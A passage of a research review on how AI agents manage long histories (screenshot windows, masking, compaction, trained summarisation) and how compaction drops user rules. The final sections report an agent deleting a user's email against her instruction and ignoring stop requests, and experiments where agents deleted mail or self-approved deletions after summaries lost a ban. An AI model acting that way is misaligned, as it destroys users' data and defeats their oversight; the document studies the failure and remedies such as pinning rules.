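From turn 21 to turn 30, the model processes 20 images with folding and 200 with a sliding window. However, just after a fold the agent sees only 11 screenshots instead of 20. Folding needs no second model to write summaries, and it always gives the same result for the same history. The developers also used it in training, so the model learned from histories in the form it would later receive.

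Qwen-CUA scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, compared with 73.3% for the earlier Qwen3.7. This gain is weak evidence that folding helps, because the developers changed the training too. Qwen-CUA also averaged only 14 turns on these tasks, so a typical run ended before the first fold.

OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks, and Qwen-CUA took an average of 219 turns on each. A run of that length involves 20 folds, and by the end the window holds less than a tenth of the screenshots the agent received. Qwen-CUA fully completed 18.5% of these tasks.

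### Drawing the actions onto old screenshots

NorthCUA, a family of agents from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, also keeps a limited number of recent screenshots and keeps the text of actions and results for longer. On each past screenshot, its harness draws what the agent did next: a marker where it clicked, a line along the path of a drag, an arrow for the direction of scrolling, or a label with the text it typed. It leaves the newest screenshot unmarked so that nothing covers what the agent needs to see.

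Marking the screenshot is another way, besides a written note, to deal with the problem of bare coordinates. The model can see which button was under the pointer, and it can compare the marked screenshot with the next one to see what the click changed. This helps only while the image stays in the window. Marking a screenshot also changes a part of the request that the model has already processed, so it has to process that image again. Qwen-CUA's procedure avoids such changes between folds.

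NorthCUA's harness also removes old click positions from the text history before compacting it, because those positions may be wrong once a page has changed or the agent has switched to another application. It keeps the complete record separately for evaluation and training.

### Three ways to keep old images

In *EGOUSEBENCH*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of keeping old images, using newer models. In their benchmark, an agent uses a website on behalf of someone wearing a camera, for example to order the product the person is holding. The history they varied is camera footage, not screenshots of the website, and each turn adds a batch of frames covering eight seconds.

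All three versions keep the first batch and the two most recent ones in full. Keeping the first batch preserves any clue that appears only at the start, as in the T-shaped maze. For the batches in between, the first version keeps every frame, the second keeps every other frame, and the third replaces each batch with a short description written by the agent. The table gives success rates on 47 tasks.

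| Model | All frames | Every other frame | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 85.1% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.4% | 63.8% | 48.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.6% | 36.2% | 48.9% |

No version was best for all three models, and keeping every frame was not the best choice for any of them. The differences are small in absolute terms. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the gap between 85.1% and 89.4% is two tasks. DeepSeek's results vary most, with seven more successes when it kept half the frames than when it relied on its own descriptions. Chen and colleagues found runs in which a description was missing or wrong and the agent could not correct its mistake because the original frames were gone.

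### When more history stops helping

In every experiment that compared some history with none, keeping a few past steps helped, especially where the agent would otherwise repeat itself. The gains levelled off after about four past steps for the models in the WorkArena and OSWorld studies, and after one for the phone agent, which also had a running note.

Beyond that point, extra images can make a model less accurate. In one case in *HiconAgent* (2025), a small model chose the correct control when given no past steps or one, but the wrong control when given two. A version trained on histories of varying length still chose correctly with two. This is a single example, but it suggests that the useful length of a history depends on training as well as the task.

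Where the gains end probably also depends on task length. The WorkArena agents had at most 15 steps, and the phone tasks averaged fewer than seven. Four or five past steps cover much of a run that short, so these results don't establish that four are enough for a task of 200 turns. They also don't cover the strongest current models. The best model in the WorkArena history experiment was GPT-5.1, which is about a year old, and the OSWorld and phone results come from models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested a recent frontier model, but with camera footage and on few tasks.

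For long tasks, the size of the window may matter less than what the agent writes down while it can still see the screen. Even with Qwen-CUA's window of 20 screenshots, a price that was on the screen 40 turns ago is available only if the agent mentioned it in its text or goes back to look.

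## How long histories are shortened, and what it does to task success

Coding agents read mostly text, but a long run can fill their context window too, because a single source file or test log may take thousands of tokens. Most harnesses therefore shorten the history by dropping old observations or replacing old turns with a summary.

### What a long context costs

The harness resends the whole history on every turn. If each of 100 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the final context is 200,000 tokens long, but the model reads about 10 million tokens in total. Even if prompt caching cuts the price of repeated tokens to a fifth, those 10 million cost as much as 2.2 million new ones, which is eleven times the final context.

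The model's output also becomes more expensive as the context grows, because the model computes over everything already in the context to produce each new token. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of generating a token on rented processors with a 256,000-token window and a 16,000-token window. Each token cost 3.6 times as much with the longer window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Users often don't notice, because providers usually quote one price per token whatever the length of the input.

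Models may also fail to use a long input well even when it fits in the window, depending on the task. Frontier models get nearly everything right on RULER, a standard test that mostly involves finding planted facts in a long text. OOLONG-synth requires a model to keep track of many items at once. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's performance on it starts to decline at about 40,000 tokens, although the model has a window of a million. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the basic tasks, but all of them did much worse on harder versions. Newer models may cope better.

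### Errors that lead to more errors

A full history also contains the agent's mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these cause further mistakes. Models were given a dictionary of common words, each with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task takes no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the run went on.

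To separate the effect of length from the effect of errors, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfectly accurate, so length alone had little effect on them, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

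Reasoning doesn't protect a model as well when the earlier error concerns the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem, asked them to check it, and then had them solve the problem themselves. On hard questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% correct to 18%. GPT-5 hardly changed on those questions but fell from 88% to 82% on the 2025 ones. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. A coding agent whose first repair has failed is in a situation more like this test than like the running total.

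Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, fitted a mathematical model to results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by writing a patch that passes hidden tests. In the best fit, the error rate per step was 7.1 times higher after a failed attempt. Some of that increase may be because agents tend to fail hard tasks again even from a fresh start.

Keeping the text of a failed command in the history can make a very small model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. After the harness recorded a failed tool call and its error message, the chance that a model would choose the same call again, out of four options, rose from 6% to 54%. Most of this increase came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of what the error message said. Deleting the whole attempt made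 exact repeats even more frequent, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Keeping old errors in the history can also be useful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent made an error, recovered, and later made another. Agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type as the earlier one, and from 47.5% of those of a different type. An agent can apparently reuse a correction that is still in its context, so a harness that removes all record of errors may also remove the corrections.

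### Masking and compaction, step by step

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, a study from the software company JetBrains, give precise versions of the two main methods.

Masking has one setting, the window M. Before each call, the harness does the following:

1. It leaves the last M turns unchanged.
2. In every older turn, it keeps the reasoning and the action.
3. It replaces the observation in each of those older turns with a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity."

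Before the agent takes turn t, the harness masks the observations from every turn earlier than t − M.

Compaction has two settings, N for the number of turns to summarise and M for the number to keep:

1. The harness lets turns accumulate until there are N + M since the last summary.
2. It sends the previous summary and the oldest N of those turns to a model, which writes a new summary.
3. It builds a new context from the general instructions, the user's request, the new summary and the last M turns.

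The JetBrains researchers set M to 10 for both methods and N to 21 for compaction, so the first summary came after 31 turns and later ones every 21 turns.

Masking shortens the context a lot because observations made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. With turns of 2,000 tokens, each masked turn shrinks to about 320. After 100 turns, the context holds about 49,000 tokens instead of 200,000, and the model has processed 3.2 million in total instead of 10 million. The financial saving can be smaller because masking interferes with prompt caching in the same way as a sliding window of screenshots. The masked context still grows by about 320 tokens a turn, whereas compaction keeps the context between about 20,000 and 62,000 tokens plus the summary, however long the run lasts.

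*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding agents compact their history based on its length, not the number of turns, usually when the context reaches 90–95% of the window. Some summarise the user's request along with everything else.

The repair example from the first section is too short for these settings, so the table uses smaller ones, M = 1 and N = 2, to show the difference. It gives what the model would read after turn 3, leaving out the model's reasoning.

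| | Full history | Masking | Compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Make the test pass, don't change the test files | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Turn 1 | Ran `pytest` → one failure: `test_valid_at_expiry` | Ran `pytest` → output omitted | Summary of turns 1 and 2: `test_valid_at_expiry` fails; line 42 of `auth/tokens.py` uses `<` |
| Turn 2 | Opened `auth/tokens.py` → line 42 is `return now < expires_at` | Opened `auth/tokens.py` → output omitted | Included in the summary above |
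| Turn 3 | Changed `<` to `<=` in line 42 → file saved | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Masking has removed the name of the failing test, which the agent can recover by running `pytest` again, and the old contents of line 42, which were no longer true. The summary keeps the test name but also presents the `<` as current, so the model has to correct this using the edit in turn 3. If the next summary repeats the error, it stays in the context until the agent reopens the file.

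### Masking against summaries

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a research coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 250 turns. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
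| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

For Qwen3-Coder, masking cut the total cost of the 500 tasks from about $645 to $305 without reducing the number solved. The differences in success in the first four rows are small enough to be due to chance. Writing summaries required an extra model call and had no consistent benefit.

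Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is the exception, solving about 20 fewer tasks with masking and 45 fewer with summaries. Both losses were statistically significant. Thinking alone can't explain them, since Qwen3-32B with thinking solved no fewer tasks. A method that is harmless for one model may therefore reduce another's task success.

Summaries also made some runs longer. With thinking turned off, Gemini took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. The researchers suggest that a summary can obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the cost of a task.

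The right window size depends on the harness. When the researchers masked in OpenHands with a window of 10 turns (M = 10), performance dropped sharply, and masking matched summaries only at M = 58. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, while SWE-agent removes them, so ten turns in OpenHands contain less useful information.

A combination of the two methods masked throughout and wrote a summary only after 53 turns. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, it cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone, and solved slightly more tasks. With the original N = 21, the combination made the agent less cost-efficient because frequent summaries added model calls and interfered with caching.

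### Longer tasks and stronger models

The JetBrains study used 2025 models and fairly short runs. Salle and colleagues tested newer models on tasks that take hours, using the coding agent OpenCode. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it improves a small language model through further training.

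The first experiment varied the length at which compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. This made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later, but only 0.38 when it began at 160,000.

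Starting earlier means compacting more often. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted 28 times per run on average and GPT-5.4 compacted 15 times. But frequency alone doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex did worse from about eight onward. Newer models may write better summaries, or they may have been trained more on continuing from one, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

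The researchers then compared five strategies, all starting at 160,000 tokens. The table shows their effect on PaperBench scores, relative to the agent's own summaries.

| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes its own summary | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Own summary, plus removal of old tool outputs | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
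| Own summary, plus full history saved to a file | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
| Older reasoning removed before the summary | No loss | 0.43 | No loss |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, writes the summary | No clear loss | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No strategy clearly beat the agent's own summaries on any of the three benchmarks. Removing old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 16 points out of 100, perhaps because the summary then contained what the agent had done but not why. Using a cheaper model to write the summaries worked in only one of three pairings, Haiku summarizing for Opus. Salle and colleagues point out that these two models come from the same company, which might explain why that pairing worked.

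Saving the full history didn't help, even though it let the agent look up anything the summary had left out. The researchers attribute this to the tasks, which already leave most of the important information on disk. An agent rebuilding a program has its source code, build script and test results in files, so after a compaction it can read them to see how far it has got. The goal never changes, and no user adds anything during the run. A saved transcript therefore adds little, and the agent can benefit from it only if it suspects that something is missing. The researchers don't establish why the extra file made GPT-5.3-Codex perform worse, but reading old records back in may have used up context space and led to more compactions.

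In the repair example, too, a summary that omits the edit to line 42 does little damage, because the edit is in the file. But the user's ban on changing the test files is only in the conversation, and a good score doesn't show whether the summary preserved it.

These results come from three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs per setting, so they would have missed small effects. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. Belcak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks with much shorter contexts, mostly between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy with frequent compaction. On software tasks, performance did not collapse even when each context allowed only one action.

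Compaction works badly when the answer depends on almost everything the agent has read. Salle and colleagues cite earlier research that tested an agent built on GPT-5 with compaction. It scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding a few facts in a large collection of documents, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, which requires information from nearly every line of the input.

### Training an agent to choose when to compact

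A length limit can force an agent's history to be shortened halfway through an investigation, when the agent still needs the details. A better time might be after it has found the cause of a bug and before it starts the repair. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (*AutoCompact*, 2026) trained Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small coding model, to choose when to shorten its history by calling a `compact()` tool.

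A stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, first monitored the agent's runs and corrected three kinds of mistake: compacting the history at the wrong time, leaving important information out of the summary, and failing to use the summary afterwards. The agent was then trained on 1,052 of these corrected runs. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, rewarded the agent only for solving the task.

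The comparison includes *CompactionRL* (2026), which also trains a model on tasks and summaries together but leaves the timing to a length limit.

| Method | When it compacts | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, full history | Never | 30.4% |
| Untrained model, fixed limit | At about 16,000 tokens | 28.8% |
| *CompactionRL* | At about 16,000 tokens | 32.7% |
| *AutoCompact*, corrected runs only | When the model chooses | 32.2% |
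| *AutoCompact*, with reinforcement learning | When the model chooses | 39.6% |

The full history always fitted in the 256,000-token window, so none of the 9.2-point gain came from avoiding overflow. The training seems to have made the model a better coding agent in general, and that probably explains more of the gain than compaction does. When the researchers ran the fully trained model on a budget of $4 per task but ignored its calls to `compact()`, it solved only 1.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On a budget of $0.10, it solved 19.9 points fewer, so compaction mainly helped the agent get more done for the same money.

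An agent can record the right facts in a summary and still recommend the wrong next step. After the first stage of training, one agent noted an unresolved syntax error in its summary but recommended finishing the task, and the patch failed with a syntax error. After reinforcement learning, the agent's summary for the same task included a recommendation to check the code first, and the run succeeded.

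### Training on what a summary should preserve

Rewarding only task success gives little information about individual summaries, because a run may include several and a good one can precede an unrelated mistake. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) tests summaries more directly, by whether they lead the agent to act as it would have with the full history. A summary that passes this test is close to a sufficient statistic in the theory of belief states.

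After each summary m, their method lets the agent continue and adds up the following quantity for every token of its later actions, until the next compaction or the end of the run:

D(m) = Σ KL( π(· | shortened context) ‖ π(· | full history) )

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, with zero meaning they are identical. The method gives a higher reward to summaries with a lower D. It also directly trains the model to act after a summary more as it would with the full history.

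The researchers tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

| Training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success, no compaction | 128,000 | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| Reward for success, with compaction | 32,000 | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| *RECAP* | 32,000 | 62.8% | 51.1% |

With a quarter of the window, *RECAP* nearly matched the long-context agent on research questions and recovered about half the loss on coding tasks. Rewarding better summaries without training the later actions lowered the research score to 56.7% but raised the coding score to 47.9%. Apparently an agent has to learn to continue from a summary as well as to write one. The approach treats behaviour under the full history as the standard, including any tendency to repeat old mistakes, and the reward for solving the task only partly corrects for this.

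Agents trained with one kind of history may not do well with another. The long-context agent in the *RECAP* experiments got considerably worse when shorter windows forced it to compact its history. Conversely, *CompactionRL* reports that its gains do not consistently carry over to runs without compaction.

### Frontier models with control of their own context

Some recent models can manage their context without special training in the tools involved. In the Nvidia report *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in the company's open-source harness. Each model could see how full its context was, replace any range of past events with a summary, and retrieve the originals from an archive. In the comparison runs, the harness wrote a summary when the context was 80% full and kept the ten most recent events.

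The biggest gain was on OfficeQA Pro v2, a set of 90 questions about US government finances that require searching long documents. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% correctly when it managed its own context and 21% when the harness did. Part of the gap may come from the rule of keeping ten recent events, because a few long documents can nearly fill a window that small. The advantage shrank as the limit rose, and it was much smaller on a set of machine learning competitions, which probably need less context.

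The models used these tools very differently. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro shortened their context in 42–53% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in only 4%. When warned that its context was nearly full, Opus usually gave its answer and stopped. GPT-6.1 Sol made the largest cuts, typically reducing its context to about a quarter of its previous size, and went back to the archive after 19% of its compactions.

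Kimi K3 saved the most input. With the 32,000-token limit, it read 41% fewer tokens when it controlled compaction itself than when the harness did, and it scored slightly higher (43% against 41%). But it tended to compact too early. Devoto and colleagues normally told the models to consider compacting only when the context was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi typically started compacting when a 128,000-token context was 29% full, and both Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than under the harness's control at limits of 128,000 tokens or more. Kimi's developers had penalised overly long runs during training, which may have taught it to save space even when it had plenty.

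## How instructions are lost when a history is summarised

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an AI agent had started deleting email from her inbox without permission. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can manage a user's email, calendar and other accounts. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she said that the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

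Her instruction was a side constraint, meaning that it limited how the agent could do the task without changing the task itself. A side constraint stays in force until the user withdraws it.

### What is known about the inbox case

Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but the commands continued until she ran to the computer hosting the agent and ended its processes.

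Yue herself attributed this to compaction, but outsiders can't check her explanation because the public accounts include neither the summary nor a full log. She also mentioned another possible cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed one, but had not yet worked that part out. The agent later admitted breaking her instruction, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can explain its earlier behaviour only from the text in its context window.

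A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones from Yue. Either the harness did not pass her messages to the model while it was working, or the model disregarded them. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". All of her messages contained other words.

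Accounts of the damage also differ. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which is based on one press report, describes only an attempt to delete them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford responded to the case by calling for end-to-end audits of what went wrong. An audit of this case would need the summary that replaced Yue's conversation.

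### A controlled version

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a mailbox of 460 messages (about 157,000 tokens) and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told to. The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. The agent's delete tool required no approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against deletion. A scripted user told the agent to keep going and never approved a deletion.

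The researchers ran the task 20 times up to the compaction, then continued each run with five different wordings of "keep going", for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before the compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the first message after the compaction repeated the rule, it deleted email in 13. Because the sessions share 20 starting points, these rates are less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

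A quarter of the sessions continued from a summary that still contained the rule, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions continued from one that didn't. In one case, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional mail and spam. This may be why repeating the rule didn't fully work, since the agent could have had both a ban on acting and a summary that described deletion as its task. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

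### How often a summary keeps a rule

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built the CONPACT test suite. They wrote 15 side constraints of five types, which limit the agent's actions ("don't send any messages"), the information it may reveal, the process it follows, its choice between equally good options, or the form of its replies. They inserted each constraint into the first user message of 50 long histories in each of three settings (tool use, online research and ordinary chat). After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the new context still contained the constraint. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with all of them.

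The table gives the percentage of rules that remained. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, except those for GPT-5.4-mini, which were 220,000. "General" is an Anthropic prompt for summarising the current state, next steps and anything else helpful. "Structured" is the prompt OpenClaw uses, which has a heading for constraints and preferences.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
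| Keep the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, general | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The average of all 24 results is 17%, but it combines very different methods. The two methods that don't write summaries kept almost nothing, the open models averaged about 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%. The chat test is also harsh, because the researchers built each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations. A model might reasonably assume that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied, although the rules began with "For the rest of this session".

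Summaries of longer histories lost more rules. In the tool-use setting, the best results were about 90% with histories of 10,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew with the input. With the structured prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 530 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 630 for one of 100,000, so ten times as much material had to fit into nearly the same space. The same model kept more of the rules that came later in the history, with 36% kept from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction.

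Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, along with the histories of the coding agents that worked on them. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, but losing them seemed to matter less. After compaction, gpt-oss-120b still chose the response that respected the constraint 80–86% of the time, compared with 93–98% when the researchers restated it. Many of the constraints may describe things a coding agent would do anyway.

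### Rules lost by stronger coding agents

Unlike CONPACT, the compaction study by Salle and colleagues included frontier models. It measured what happened to rules as well as task scores. In ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding benchmark, the first message contains three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary replaces that message, so the agent keeps the rules only if the summary repeats them.

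On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each new summary builds on the last, so a rule that one summary omits is unlikely to return. Part of the increase probably comes from differences between models, because those that lost more rules also summarised more often and so dominate the later averages. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three. GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

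Salle and colleagues also examined SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. From 44 sessions they extracted 269 constraints that still applied when a compaction took place, and found that the next summary preserved 81% of them. The loss depended on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
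| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Instructions on how to work were lost about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. With a second judge model, the overall loss rate was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the broad pattern was the same.

The 81% is much higher than CONPACT's 17% and is probably a better guide to everyday coding, because the constraints came from the sessions themselves and concerned the work in progress, whereas most of CONPACT's were unrelated to the surrounding text. Even in these sessions, a single compaction removed more than a third of the instructions about what not to touch.

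### Why the goal survives and the rule doesn't

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, such as the goal, the files it has changed and the next step. It may leave out a rule about how to work because it can continue without one, though perhaps not in a way the user would accept.

A lost rule is also hard to recover because it usually exists only in the conversation, like the ban on changing test files in the repair example. An agent can't tell from looking at an inbox that the owner wants to approve deletions.

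*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence that rules are lost in the summary itself. In these tests, an agent first received a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries, and in 53% when it continued from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that remained fell from 88% to 23%.

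### From a missing rule to a broken one

An agent that has lost a rule may still follow it. Across seven models, Chen found violation rates of 0% when the rule was in the full history, 30% after one compaction, and 47% when the agent had never received the rule. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by 6 for general safety norms, such as not exposing secret keys, which models often follow without being told.

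In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of losing an instruction. They put five models in simulated workplaces where a forbidden shortcut became available partway through a legitimate task, and wrote summaries that either included or omitted the rule against it. The table compares their results with those of the other studies.

| Study | Rule broken when the summary contained it | Rule broken when it was missing |
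|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 0% of 100 runs | 87% of 100 runs |
| Chen | 0% of 18 runs | 40% of 63 runs |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 8% of 25 sessions | 37% of 75 sessions |
| Salle and colleagues, SWE-chat | 19% of 137 constraints | 29% of 24 constraints |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | 0.3% of 1,040 cases | 0.6% of 3,940 cases |

The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance, so Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropped rules caused violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs that broke a rule had done so before the first compaction, so a summary can't have caused those early violations.

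The studies differ so much mainly because not all of them gave the agent an opportunity to break the rule after compaction. Ying and colleagues and Chen always did. In ordinary work the opportunity may never arise, and half of the constraints that disappeared in SWE-chat never became relevant again. A lost rule is most dangerous when the obvious next step would break it, as when the agent has just drawn up a list of emails to delete.

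### Rules also weaken without compaction

Some of these failures may instead occur because models follow a rule less reliably as the text after it grows, even if the rule is still in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this without compaction. The agents read a file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions, and then worked through a debugging conversation of up to 25 turns.

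Mistral Large 3 obeyed a rule against bullet points in 73% of its replies at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. In the same conversations, it always included a required incident number. Three of the four models with detailed results had this gap between prohibitions and requirements, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules at any conversation length. Gamage attributes the decline to the model giving the rules less attention as the context fills up. A required phrase also appears in all of the agent's earlier replies, which may prompt the model to repeat it, while obeying a prohibition adds no such example. Gamage did not test whether more serious rules, such as bans on revealing passwords, weaken in the same way.

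Wang and colleagues have data on both explanations. In one test, gpt-oss-120b could reply or use tools freely, and the researchers measured how often it complied with six of the rules. Its behaviour happened to comply 28% of the time without the rule, compared with 73% when the rule was at the start of a full history, 32% after compaction, and nearly 100% when the researchers added the rule after the summary. A long history therefore weakened the rule's effect, and compaction removed most of what remained.

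Smaller models may fail to follow an instruction in a long history even when nothing has been summarised. In a multiple-choice version of the test, a rule at the start of a full history raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's compliance only from 44.5% to 45.7%, although the model complied almost every time when the rule came last. Chen found no violations by GLM-5.1 when the full history included the rule, but that history was only 5,900 tokens long.

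### Keeping a rule in force

The simplest remedy is to ask for better summaries. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the general prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. In the chat setting, this raised the share preserved from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so most were still lost.

Pinning means that the harness keeps the exact text of a rule outside the part of the history that it compacts and inserts it again after every summary, so the summariser doesn't decide whether to keep the rule. In Chen's main experiment, this reduced violations from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens per compaction. It didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in the ordinary history. Pinning should also counter the effect of length, because it moves the rule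 closer to the end of the context. Gamage likewise recommends repeating rules at intervals.

Some harnesses already protect part of the context. Chen found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message. OpenClaw has a memory file that compaction does not alter, and the agent wrote Yue's rule there after the incident. But someone has to recognise in advance that a sentence is a rule worth protecting, and users mostly give such instructions in passing.

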